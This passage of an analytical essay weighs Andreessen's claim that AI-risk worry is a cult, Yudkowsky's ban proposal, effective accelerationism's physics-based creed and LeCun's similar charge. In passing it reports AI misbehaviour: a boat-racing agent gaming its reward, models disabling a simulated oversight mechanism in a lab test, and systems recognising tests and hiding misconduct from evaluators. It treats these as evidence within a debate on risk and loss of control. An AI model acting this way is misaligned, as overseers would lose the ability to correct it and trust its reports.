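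Andreessen tells readers to watch what the worried builders of AI do instead of what they say. Their actions are fair evidence about their sincerity, but people might keep building a technology they fear because they think others would build it anyway. In *Time* in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky had described researchers who reasoned this way and called the result "a stupid state of affairs".

Jacobs doesn't believe there is any plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he concluded that Andreessen had never seriously addressed whether it would, because telling people they are in a cult doesn't answer the question.

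### Code without wants

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, meaning that it gives AI a property that things of its kind can't have. He argues that animals and people fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to, whereas AI is "math – code – computers" that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

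This argument works only if living things alone can pursue goals in a way that matters. Chess programs suggest that machines can too. Stockfish, one of the strongest, didn't evolve and presumably feels nothing when it loses, but it will trap a careless opponent's queen. The opponent can best predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. A dangerous AI system would need "goals" only in this sense.

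Yudkowsky, Andreessen's best-known opponent, had already argued in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that the danger doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. He wrote that it comes from powerful systems that "optimize hard" for some outcome. Such a system would neither love nor hate people, but it could use their atoms for something else. He compared people facing a hostile superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish. Andreessen links to this article, published ten weeks before his essay, but he answers a different claim, that machines will come alive and turn murderous.

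Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen, made a similar complaint in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (June 2023). Patel agreed with him on much, including the harm that careless regulation can do, but thought Andreessen had dismissed the worry about misaligned AI without engaging with it. Patel argued that people might fail to control AI systems as those systems reached and surpassed human ability, and that calling them code doesn't show that people would succeed.

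The word "code" also suggests that an engineer wrote each behaviour down and could look it up. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes a different process, in which people write a relatively small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system starts to talk like a person. Nobody chooses most of what those numbers then do.

Earlier in his essay, Andreessen forecast that every child would have an AI tutor that was "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and offered "the machine version of infinite love". Jacobs calls this a bait and switch, because Andreessen credits AI with virtues when he praises it but treats it as only a program when somebody fears it. Andreessen could reasonably reply that the tutor will merely behave as a patient and loving person would, but a program that can act compassionately without feeling compassion could also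 act ruthlessly without feeling malice.

Whether people control what AI does is a factual question, and years before Andreessen wrote, OpenAI had published a case that casts doubt on that control. Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The developers rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course, and they expected it to finish the race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

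The boat example shows that software with no will to live can pursue an assigned goal in ways its developers did not intend. A toaster can't discover a strategy that its maker never thought of. The example gives much less support to a forecast of extinction, because people chose the reward and could see what had gone wrong. It doesn't show that an AI system would form a lasting aim of its own, or that it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

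Andreessen has since raised his estimate of what AI can do. On 20 May 2026 his firm posted *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. In June, *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (Hale, 2026) reported that he said in the interview that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. According to ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots*, he dated the change to the release of models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. He gave this as his personal assessment and cited no scientific definition or industry consensus.

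This doesn't strictly contradict the comparison with a toaster, because a machine could be as intelligent as a person and still want nothing. But the comparison was reassuring partly because toasters can do so little, and Andreessen no longer thinks that of AI. The pessimists' argument requires both great ability and a badly chosen goal, and he now accepts that AI has much of that ability. The interview also covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Users give an agent a goal and expect it to pursue it, so "it doesn't have goals" can now mean only that AI has no goals of its own.

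His explanation of the fear has changed less. In a June interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he said many of the most common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity.

### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Andreessen asks what hypothesis the pessimists are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are good questions. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and many scientists use the same rule of thumb.

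In *Time*, Yudkowsky claimed that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. This is falsifiable, because building such a system and surviving would be strong evidence against it. But if the claim is true, the test would kill everyone who might learn from it. Yudkowsky also wrote that the key thresholds might not be obvious and that nobody could calculate in advance "what happens when", so in 2023 he had no precise answer to Andreessen's question about when danger would be near.

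Andreessen's own claim that AI "will not destroy the world" has the same problem, since nobody can directly test it for systems far more capable than people until somebody builds one. Both sides must rely on indirect evidence, and they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Andreessen places it on people who want restrictions, arguing that anyone can imagine a disaster that nobody can rule out, while a ban would certainly mean giving up a great deal. Yudkowsky places it on the builders, and says that the standards engineers apply to an ordinary bridge would shut down the whole field. A rule about falsifiability can't settle that disagreement, which is about how much risk a society should accept and who should decide.

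Researchers can already test many of the smaller claims behind the fear. If AI systems tend to undermine the people who oversee them, some should do so when an experimenter gives them the chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory test in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. If they had left it alone, the result would have counted against this part of the fear.

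Reassuring results would be stronger evidence if AI systems couldn't recognise tests. Yudkowsky says in a 2026 essay that the latest systems usually can recognise them, and that they may try to hide misconduct from an evaluator. But Andreessen's objection would fully apply to a pessimist who used this to dismiss every reassuring result.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has partly answered the question of how near the danger is. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded which ones AI models could finish. In early 2025 the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people about 50 minutes, and that length had been growing exponentially since 2019. The measure tracks what AI systems can do but doesn't show whether they would use their abilities against people.

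In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control only "weakly plausible", which people who treated the danger as an article of faith would hardly have done. Their grade also gives Andreessen some support, since most of the evidence comes from artificial settings. But weak evidence of a danger is a poor basis for his certainty that there is none. None of these studies examined a system much more capable than people, so the forecasts of extinction and of a good outcome are both still extrapolations.

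### Airstrikes and nuclear war

Andreessen says the believers want "bizarre and extreme restrictions", ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He also says their position "is already calling for physical violence". He links the word "airstrikes" to Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

Yudkowsky wrote that article in response to the open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause. He refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would shut down the big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system.

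Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that preventing extinction by AI should come before preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing "to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

Andreessen is right that this proposal includes military force and a risk of nuclear war, but he wrongly presents nuclear war as one of the restrictions Yudkowsky wanted. Later in the essay he goes further and writes of "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", which the article doesn't propose. His link for "nuclear war" leads to a blog post whose title accuses "lunatics" of being willing to *risk* one.

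Yudkowsky had corrected this reading before Andreessen published. In an addendum dated 31 March 2023, he said the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He had meant the risk that a nuclear power would retaliate after conventional weapons destroyed one of its data centres.

But the confusion was partly Yudkowsky's own fault. In an earlier podcast he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against a country that defied them. A commenter brought this up in the 2026 LessWrong discussion of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and another reader pointed to Yudkowsky's retraction, in which he apologised for the phrasing and said he didn't endorse the idea as policy.

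Yudkowsky also objects to the word "violence". He argues that laws and treaties are backed by force, but people can learn the rules, obey them and stay safe, which isn't true of a mob or a bomber. The distinction works well for domestic laws and signed treaties, but less well for an attack on a country that never agreed to the ban. Yudkowsky conceded in his addendum that threatening such an attack would be "extraordinary", though he cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter, among the people Andreessen treats as a single cult, was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit themselves to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

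The proposal was also unusual among critics of AI. The open letter, which many more people supported, contained no call for airstrikes. Jacobs calls Yudkowsky about as "out-there" as a critic of AI can get, and notes that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky's position as typical of the critics.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay argues against violence by individuals. He says a ban would have to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all the others. If somebody stopped one researcher or one company, others would buy the chips and carry on. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of humanity.

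Some of his readers found this unsatisfying because it seemed to imply that murder is wrong only when it doesn't work. One reader reported that Yudkowsky had rejected that interpretation on Twitter, and that other people in AI safety had said plainly that such attacks are evil.

The readers were discussing a recent firebombing aimed at Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One quoted the criminal complaint, in which the attacker reportedly wrote that anyone who urges others to kill must "lead by example". Another had heard that at least two activist groups had rejected his open interest in violence. Andreessen warned in 2023 that cults can slide into "violence and death", and the attack shows that fear of AI can accompany violence. But if activists did turn the man away, the attack is poor evidence that the movement encourages violence.

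The harm that enforcing Yudkowsky's plan could cause doesn't tell us whether AI is dangerous, because a true belief can have terrible implications. It does matter for deciding what governments should do, and there Andreessen's objection to the plan is serious. But the objection doesn't apply to a law that requires a company to test its product.

### The brackets in Wikipedia's definition

Andreessen supports the cult charge by quoting Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, with his own words added in square brackets. The table compares each phrase of the definition with fear of AI and with the better world that Andreessen himself forecasts.

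| Wikipedia's phrase | Andreessen's insertion | Fear of AI | Andreessen's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a group or movement" | "AI risk doomers" | Fits loosely, since members disagree about the odds and the remedy | Fits loosely: "growing legions of engineers" and their investors |
| "a coming fundamental transformation of society" | "the arrival of AI" | Fits | Fits: perhaps the most important thing civilisation has created |
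| "all things will be changed" | "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world" | Fits, but the insertion covers nearly every possible outcome | Fits: AI may help in "curing all diseases" and reaching the stars |
| "Only dramatic events" can "change the world" | Bans, airstrikes and nuclear strikes, which "prevent AI" | Poor fit: these events would stop the transformation | Poor fit: improvement has already begun and continues through ordinary business |
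| The "devout and dedicated" bring the change about or survive it | None | Doesn't fit extinction, which nobody survives | Fits: the engineers who build AI are "heroes, every one" |
| "the disaster or battle to come" | "AI apocalypse, or its prevention" | The apocalypse fits, but its prevention is the opposite of a disaster | Partly fits: a contest with China in which "we win, they lose" |
| "a new, purified world" | "AI bans" | Poor fit: this is the present world with an extra law | Fits: a "warmer and nicer" world with an infinitely patient tutor for every child |
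| "the believers will be rewarded" | Or other people at least admit that they were right | Poor fit: if the forecast came true, nobody would be left to acknowledge it | Fits in part: investors and builders could become richer |

Andreessen's bracketed comments fit the definition best where it is most general. Many people expect a technology to transform society, including people who sell it. The comparison is weaker where the definition describes a chosen group and its salvation, and Andreessen inserts nothing beside the phrase about the devout. He also has to read "change the world" as keeping the world as it is. The comparison has the same gaps when tested against scholarly definitions of millenarianism.

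His own forecast matches more of the definition, though not all of it. He expects no catastrophe before the better world and says the improvement has already started, so he resembles the progressive millennialists who improve the world step by step. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, called Andreessen's next manifesto a credo for a "Religion of Progress". The resemblance is a poor reason to ignore either Andreessen or people who fear AI, but it applies to him at least as much as to them.

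Andreessen also claims that the AI safety movement has "a full panoply of cult behaviors". He names notorious Californian groups, including the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, but doesn't describe any behavior that the movement shares with them.

His best evidence is a first-hand account, which he links to, of life at and around MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, and CFAR, an organisation that taught rationality courses. Such testimony is the kind of evidence a charge of cult-like organisation needs, and it deserves to be taken seriously. But it concerns two small organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, whereas Andreessen applies the word "cult" to "AI risk" as a whole, including industry experts and wealthy donors who had never belonged to either.

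### From cult to law

Andreessen concludes that the cult's "extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society". Few people would defend a law based only on a sect's beliefs, but his premises would have to show that concern about AI has no other basis. The two premises that could show this are that AI can't pursue goals and that nobody can test the fear, and both are at best half true. AI systems pursue assigned goals in ways their developers didn't intend, and researchers test parts of the fear, although they can't yet test all of it.

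The more modest version of Andreessen's argument holds up better. Yudkowsky's worldwide ban would be enormously expensive, depend on a threat of war and rest on a forecast that no one can check in advance. A legislator could reasonably refuse to support it on those grounds without calling anybody a cultist. The same legislator might still support cheaper measures, such as requiring developers to look for dangerous behaviour and report it, which would produce some of the evidence that Andreessen says is missing.

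Besides rejecting the ban, Andreessen wants large companies and startups to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and he wants open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers "whatsoever". He says governments should work with companies to use AI for defence, and the West should achieve "absolute global dominance" over China. He calls a Chinese victory the greatest risk of all, but he offers no test of that forecast, although he demands one from the doomers.

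He also agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, for example with biological weapons. He answers that such acts are already crimes, and that AI can help the police and the military prevent them. Someone who agrees with him that AI will not come alive and that fear of it has become a cult could still doubt that this is enough, because punishing the maker of a biological weapon comes too late for the people it kills. A rule requiring developers to check whether a model helps people make such weapons would not depend on any theory about AI's goals, so the cult charge, even if entirely true, would not be an argument against it.

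## Effective accelerationism and its own creed

By September 2023 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had both added "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, to their profiles on X. The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) found many explanations of the term, some about the laws of thermodynamics and others about generative AI. The movement was little more than a year old, and critics would soon call its founders a cult too. The founders' argument began with physics and ended with free markets.

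### A philosophy from Twitter

On 31 May 2022 a Twitter user boasted, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys". Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces the exchange, along with a newsletter that a member of the group published the same day under the name "swarthy". In ten numbered points, swarthy argued that humanity's overarching goal was "to preserve the light of consciousness", and that technology and markets, which swarthy merged into the word "technocapital", were gaining power and nobody could stop them. Swarthy thought that trying to stall progress was risky, but also warned that as technology advances, "it becomes easier to extinguish all conscious life", a warning that people who fear AI would agree with.

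The best-known founder used the name Beff Jezos, a pun on Jeff Bezos of Amazon. On 1 June he wrote that e/acc was what happened when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" trying to control AI. On 10 July he and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, posted the movement's main theoretical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Reporters had matched his voice in recorded talks to Beff Jezos's voice in live discussions on X. Verdon explained effective accelerationism at length that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). By then he ran Extropic, a startup that had raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware, so he stood to profit from the acceleration he recommended.

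The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. The e/acc founders took much of their thinking from the philosopher Nick Land, who had described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Some white supremacists also call themselves accelerationists, meaning that they want violence to hasten the collapse of society. E/acc does not share that aim.

### From heat to free markets

Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from a theory of the physicist Jeremy England, called dissipative adaptation. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy, as the Earth does from the Sun, may rearrange itself into forms that are better at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. England proposed that this tendency could help explain how life began. The mathematics behind it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. If the process releases heat Q into surroundings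 at temperature T, then

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For a glass that falls and shatters, the ratio is so large that nobody ever sees the pieces reassemble.

The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and converts it to entropy, a measure of disorder. The formula doesn't support a claim this strong, because it compares a process with its own reversal, and the odds of two different futures also depend on how easily matter can reach each of them. The formula doesn't single out life either. Verdon correctly told Fridman that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass, but a bonfire of that mass would produce more than either.

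The rest of the argument extends the idea to larger and larger systems. Organisms that copy themselves use up more energy, so the founders treat evolution as a special case of the same process. Intelligence speeds up this process by letting organisms notice patterns that lead to resources. People form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete, and capitalism moves resources to the ones most useful to civilisation.

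The founders cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue that nobody should steer this process from above. In its simplest form, the theorem is df/dt = Var(f), which means that average fitness, f, rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness across the population. Suppose half of an economy's capital is in firms that grow by 2% a year and half is in firms that grow by 6%. Average growth starts at 4% and rises as the faster firms come to hold more of the capital. If every firm grows by 4%, the average stays at 4%. The founders infer that regulation slows progress by making everything more alike. They add that regulators can't see enough of a complex economy to predict what a rule will do, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spoils everything below it. They conclude that letting the free market find uses for a new technology is "much better than fear-mongering".

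The strongest part of the accelerationists' case is their point about regulators' ignorance, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Friedrich Hayek and other economists had long argued that central planners lack the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. But trying many approaches improves the average result only because firms that fail shrink or close while the others carry on. If one failure could kill everybody, no other firm would be left to learn from it. The argument therefore works for most technologies, but it fails for AI if AI could kill everyone, as people who fear it say.

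The founders briefly address the possibility of "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but not conscious. They write that nobody need worry about these because conscious intelligences would outcompete them, but they offer no evidence. They also profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They believe minds could live in machines, and they expect consciousness to reach the stars that way.

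In October 2022 a Twitter user reported meeting an e/acc follower who thought the movement's point was "letting the robots win". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called such readings a smear, writing that Beff Jezos doesn't expect AI to kill everyone and thinks a world with less consciousness would be less valuable. On this account, the two sides really disagree about whether markets will make AI serve people without anyone forcing them to. Observation could help answer that question, which is a better one than whether the universe prefers entropy.

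### From "is" to "ought"

All of this describes what happens, and concluding what people should do also requires a premise about what is good. Verdon supplied one on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said thermodynamic adaptation had produced humanity and "that process is good and we should keep it going". He called this the core thesis. In 2022, he and bayeslord had described it as following the "will of the universe".

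The universe has no will, and a process that produced people could also destroy them. One reader of the 2022 post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body would feed newer living things. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic accuses the movement of the naturalistic fallacy, here the mistake of inferring that something is good because nature does it. The critic reports that followers don't answer the objection and instead say that fighting the universe is pointless because you'll lose.

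Verdon similarly compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not. But gravity works without a movement to promote it. If regulators can slow growth, as e/acc's supporters fear, then physics doesn't settle the matter, and people must decide on other grounds whether to slow it. If regulators can't, there is no reason to oppose them. Swarthy's ten points included both the claim that technocapital "cannot be stopped" and the claim that "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW".

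Verdon tries to reconcile them by appealing to hyperstition, a belief that makes itself more likely to come true. He argues that pessimism about the future helps bring about a bad one, so he set out to spread optimism. This is sensible advice for someone starting a company, who may never try if failure looks certain, but less so for a bridge inspector, who has to look for cracks.

He also compared e/acc with effective altruism, saying that both aim to do good but measure it differently. Effective altruists, he said, add up pleasure and suffering, which could lead them to approve of people scrolling through TikTok forever. E/acc's measure is energy, which he called objective and hard to game. Its followers talk of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, a Type II civilisation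 uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy.

Energy use is easier to measure than happiness, but a long war could raise it too. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, another LessWrong thread, a commenter argues that e/acc has replaced the original goal with a proxy. The commenter suspects a committed follower would reply that entropy was the true goal all along, and that humans went astray when they began to want love, friendship and survival.

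### Decels and doomers

In e/acc, "accelerate" is both a prediction and an instruction, and the slogan "accelerate or die" makes slowing down sound like suicide. A "decel", short for decelerationist, is anyone who favours caution, and a "doomer" is someone who expects disaster. The terms overlap, but a decel isn't necessarily a doomer. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history of the movement in The New Atlantis, presents timid employees of the big technology companies as typical decels, and such people may never have thought about extinction.

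These words replace older political divisions. Asparouhova mentions an informal poll in which e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right, and Verdon told Fridman that the movement was about "up versus down". But this division has no place for someone who wants powerful AI soon and safety tests first. In March 2023 the musician Grimes suggested a middle position, "Aligned acceleration", and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later proposed a compromise called d/acc. Elon Musk builds AI and has called for its regulation. Verdon admitted this was "somewhat" of a contradiction but counted him as an ally on most things.

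Verdon said e/acc used blunt words because it was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that the two sides could argue and find an optimum together. He thought the best answer usually lay somewhere in the middle. If so, "decel" is as much a bargaining position as a description, and listeners shouldn't take it as a considered judgement of anyone's views.

The founders often insult their opponents in terms borrowed from disease or religion. In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote of "AGI alarmists", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas. In December 2023 Verdon spoke of "parasitic ideologies" and a "decel mind virus complex". Bayeslord used more religious language in a post that Asparouhova quoted in early 2024: "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". In the same post, bayeslord described work on making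 AI reliable as valuable.

Andreessen used the word "cult" more plainly than anyone else linked to e/acc, in his June 2023 essay. He was an investor who adopted the e/acc label but had not helped invent it.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen set out his own beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023 (Andreessen, 2023). *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023) describes it as 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's. "We believe" appears more than a hundred times. Andreessen promises "good news", the literal meaning of "gospel", and ends with a list of "Patron Saints" that begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The list also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet whose 1909 Futurist manifesto Andreessen paraphrases when he calls for a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

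Andreessen's economic argument is simpler than the e/acc founders'. He says growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he argues, so lasting growth depends on technology, and markets spread the benefits through falling prices. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the whole system and endorses accelerationism by name.

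In the next section, "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", which he says have fed a demoralisation campaign for six decades. His list of names for the campaign starts with "existential risk" and includes "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". These have little in common. A moderator who removes scams from a website, for example, needs no opinion about superintelligence. Andreessen says people "captured" by such ideas suffer from resentment, and that techno-optimists must help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". He writes about them as a worried family might write about a relative who had joined a cult, though he doesn't call them cultists here.

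His most serious accusation is that any delay to AI will kill people, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder". The premise is reasonable. If AI will cure diseases, people will die while they wait for the cures, and advocates of a pause should take those deaths into account.

But a full count would include the lives that a delay might save. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a safety rule held it back for a year. Six million people would die as a result of the delay. If the rule also lowered the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, any reduction above 0.075 percentage points would save more than six million lives on average. Someone who thinks the rule wouldn't reduce the risk at all will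 count only the deaths from the delay. The argument therefore depends on the estimate of risk that Andreessen refuses to discuss. "Murder" also implies an intention to kill, and a regulator who delays a product to check it has no such intention.

### Is accelerationism a faith?

Critics immediately described effective accelerationism as a faith too. The Wikipedia article *Effective accelerationism* cites two headlines from the autumn of 2023, "It's a Cult" in the technology publication The Information and "Ihr Gott ist die KI" ("Their god is AI") in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. A commentary excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project called Andreessen's manifesto "more a religious catechism". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who also criticises effective altruism, complained of the founders' "fanaticism + god complex". The charge should be tested in the same way as the one against AI safety, with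 separate evidence about content, openness to refutation, organisation and conduct.

The movement's content resembles a religious story in places. The founders write of "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and of a coming "technocapital singularity". Minds that leave their bodies for the stars would fit Robert Geraci's account of apocalyptic AI very well. But Verdon, the movement's best-known figure, doubts that there will be a singularity at any single moment, and he told Fridman that death is useful because it makes room for novelty. In that respect he offers followers less than most religions do. Andreessen denies being a utopian and says change happens "on the margin". Meyer (2023) rejects that denial in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and Andreessen's forecast of 50 billion people with goods as cheap as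 pencils goes some way beyond marginal change. Both men come closest to the progressive millennialists.

The charge is stronger on evidence. Andreessen asks the doomers for a testable hypothesis, yet he believes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". Nothing could refute this, because more technology might still solve any problem that persists. The founders' "will of the universe" can't be refuted either, since they could count civilisation's spread across the galaxy as confirmation and say that a civilisation that collapsed had adapted badly. Andreessen's claims about wages, prices and who profits from inventions are testable, and economists test them, so the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt goes too far in saying that the manifesto offers only assertion. But those claims don't establish whether an AI system more capable than people would be safe.

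E/acc shows very little sign of cult-like organisation. Verdon said that it has no formal organisation, that he shouldn't control it, and that followers may leave or start rival versions, which cults usually forbid. Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that the movement calls itself leaderless, though Beff Jezos is plainly its best-known figure. People who add "e/acc" to their profiles don't have to give up their wages or families. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms, e/acc could at most be an audience cult, the loosest kind. Most people who worry about AI would also fall outside the more organised kinds, since they too can read a forum and ignore it.

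None of these critics points to a crime committed in e/acc's name. The closest thing to a warning sign is Andreessen's use of the word "murder". He fears that people who believe they are saving humanity will excuse violence, and someone who took his accusation literally might excuse violence against regulators for the same reason. That is a reason to avoid the word, but it doesn't prove that e/acc is dangerous.

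Accelerationism seems to resemble a faith more in what its adherents believe than in how they live, and much the same is true of AI safety. Critics of each side have mostly relied on the resemblance in beliefs.

### What accelerationists answer

Fridman asked Verdon whether e/acc was a cult. Verdon replied that it was playful, and that followers joke about "thermodynamics being our god" but hold no ceremonies and wear no robes. In July 2022 one user posted "Blessed are the e/acc", and in December Beff Jezos shared an image of a "Christian faction" blessing computer chips before a training run. Verdon's reply implies that such posts were jokes, but he also said that the founders used humour to "sneak in deep truths", so a reader can't tell from the tone which ideas he would defend.

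His more substantial reply is that he fears a different disaster, in which a few companies and a government control AI between them. He told Fridman that this was one of the biggest existential risks, and that history contains many examples of what people do with such power. He called safety "the perfect cover" for it, because nobody is ever completely safe and there will always be an argument for one more control. A LessWrong commenter in *What is up with e/acc*, trying to state the movement's best case, says that a rogue AI is unlikely while regulatory capture is likely. A person can hold this view without any faith in thermodynamics. It is a good argument against licences that only large companies could afford, but a weaker one against all rules, since countries regulate aircraft without ending up with total surveillance.

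Verdon also asks people who expect doom to list the events that would lead to it and give a probability for each. He says at least one step usually turns out to be very unlikely. The request is fair, and if five steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is only about 3%. But that covers a single route, and if ten independent routes had the same odds, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be about 27%. Verdon's other technical objection is more specific and draws on nearly a decade of using AI to engineer matter. He argues that even a very intelligent system would need many costly experiments to learn to control the physical world, so it couldn't take over suddenly. This is a much better argument than an appeal to the will of the universe, and researchers can investigate it.

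### Believers and borrowers

The committed followers and the investors mean different things by effective accelerationism. Beff Jezos and bayeslord see humanity as one stage in the growth of intelligence. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. Tan wrote in a tweet, preserved in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), that he was a moderate Democrat, that e/acc was nonpartisan and that its core was technological optimism. Xenogothic, a blogger from an earlier accelerationist scene, found this very funny and called it "a centrist accelerationism".

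The philosophy may be mostly decoration for the investors. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses. Beff Jezos and Andreessen agree about where money should go. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling charity "a waste" compared with investing in startups, and Andreessen claiming that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Neither view is surprising, since Jezos is a founder raising capital and Andreessen invests it. Andreessen may still be sincere, because an investor can be drawn to a philosophy that praises what he already does.

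The e/acc movement has no formal membership to count, but its ideas still circulate. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale presented it as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, an article that Pam (2025) reposted from the website Techdirt in May 2025, attacks the movement for treating a technological imperative as inevitable.

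On 1 January 2026 Andreessen Horowitz republished an October 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the heading "Perennial" (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with Verdon for the documentary *Machine God*, was online by July 2026 with an introduction by Hsu. Its chapters include "Accelerate or Die", "Doomers Power Centralization" and one on Verdon's physics. Andreessen Horowitz promises growth, progress and abundance in its podcast description, a much less demanding message for listeners.

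## AI scientists who call existential risk an apocalyptic belief

The cult label carries more weight when it comes from a leading AI scientist than from an investor. Yann LeCun, who helped to invent deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. That year, TIME reported in its interview *Yann LeCun* that he had dismissed fears for human survival as "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult".

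LeCun repeated the charge after a Twitter user shared messages from the online chat of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. Members described "months of grief" and trouble sleeping and eating. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun called the doomsayers "apocalyptic cults" and said that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". The Decoder paraphrases François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, as saying that doomers and "singularitarians", who expect AI to bring paradise, are both eschatological cults. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world, so he was comparing them to religions as much as to cults. Chollet had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected to be dead in 10 to 20 years, and from others who expected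 "an Eden of abundance and bliss".

These are claims about what the belief does to people, and the distress was real. But a few frightened people in a chat room are not a fair sample of everyone who worries about AI. One member also told the others that "experts are wrong all the time", which a group that controlled its members' thinking would probably not allow. In May 2026 LeCun said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, found no research on how warnings about jobs affect such students. Even good research on their distress couldn't show whether the warnings were true, because accurate warnings can also depress people.

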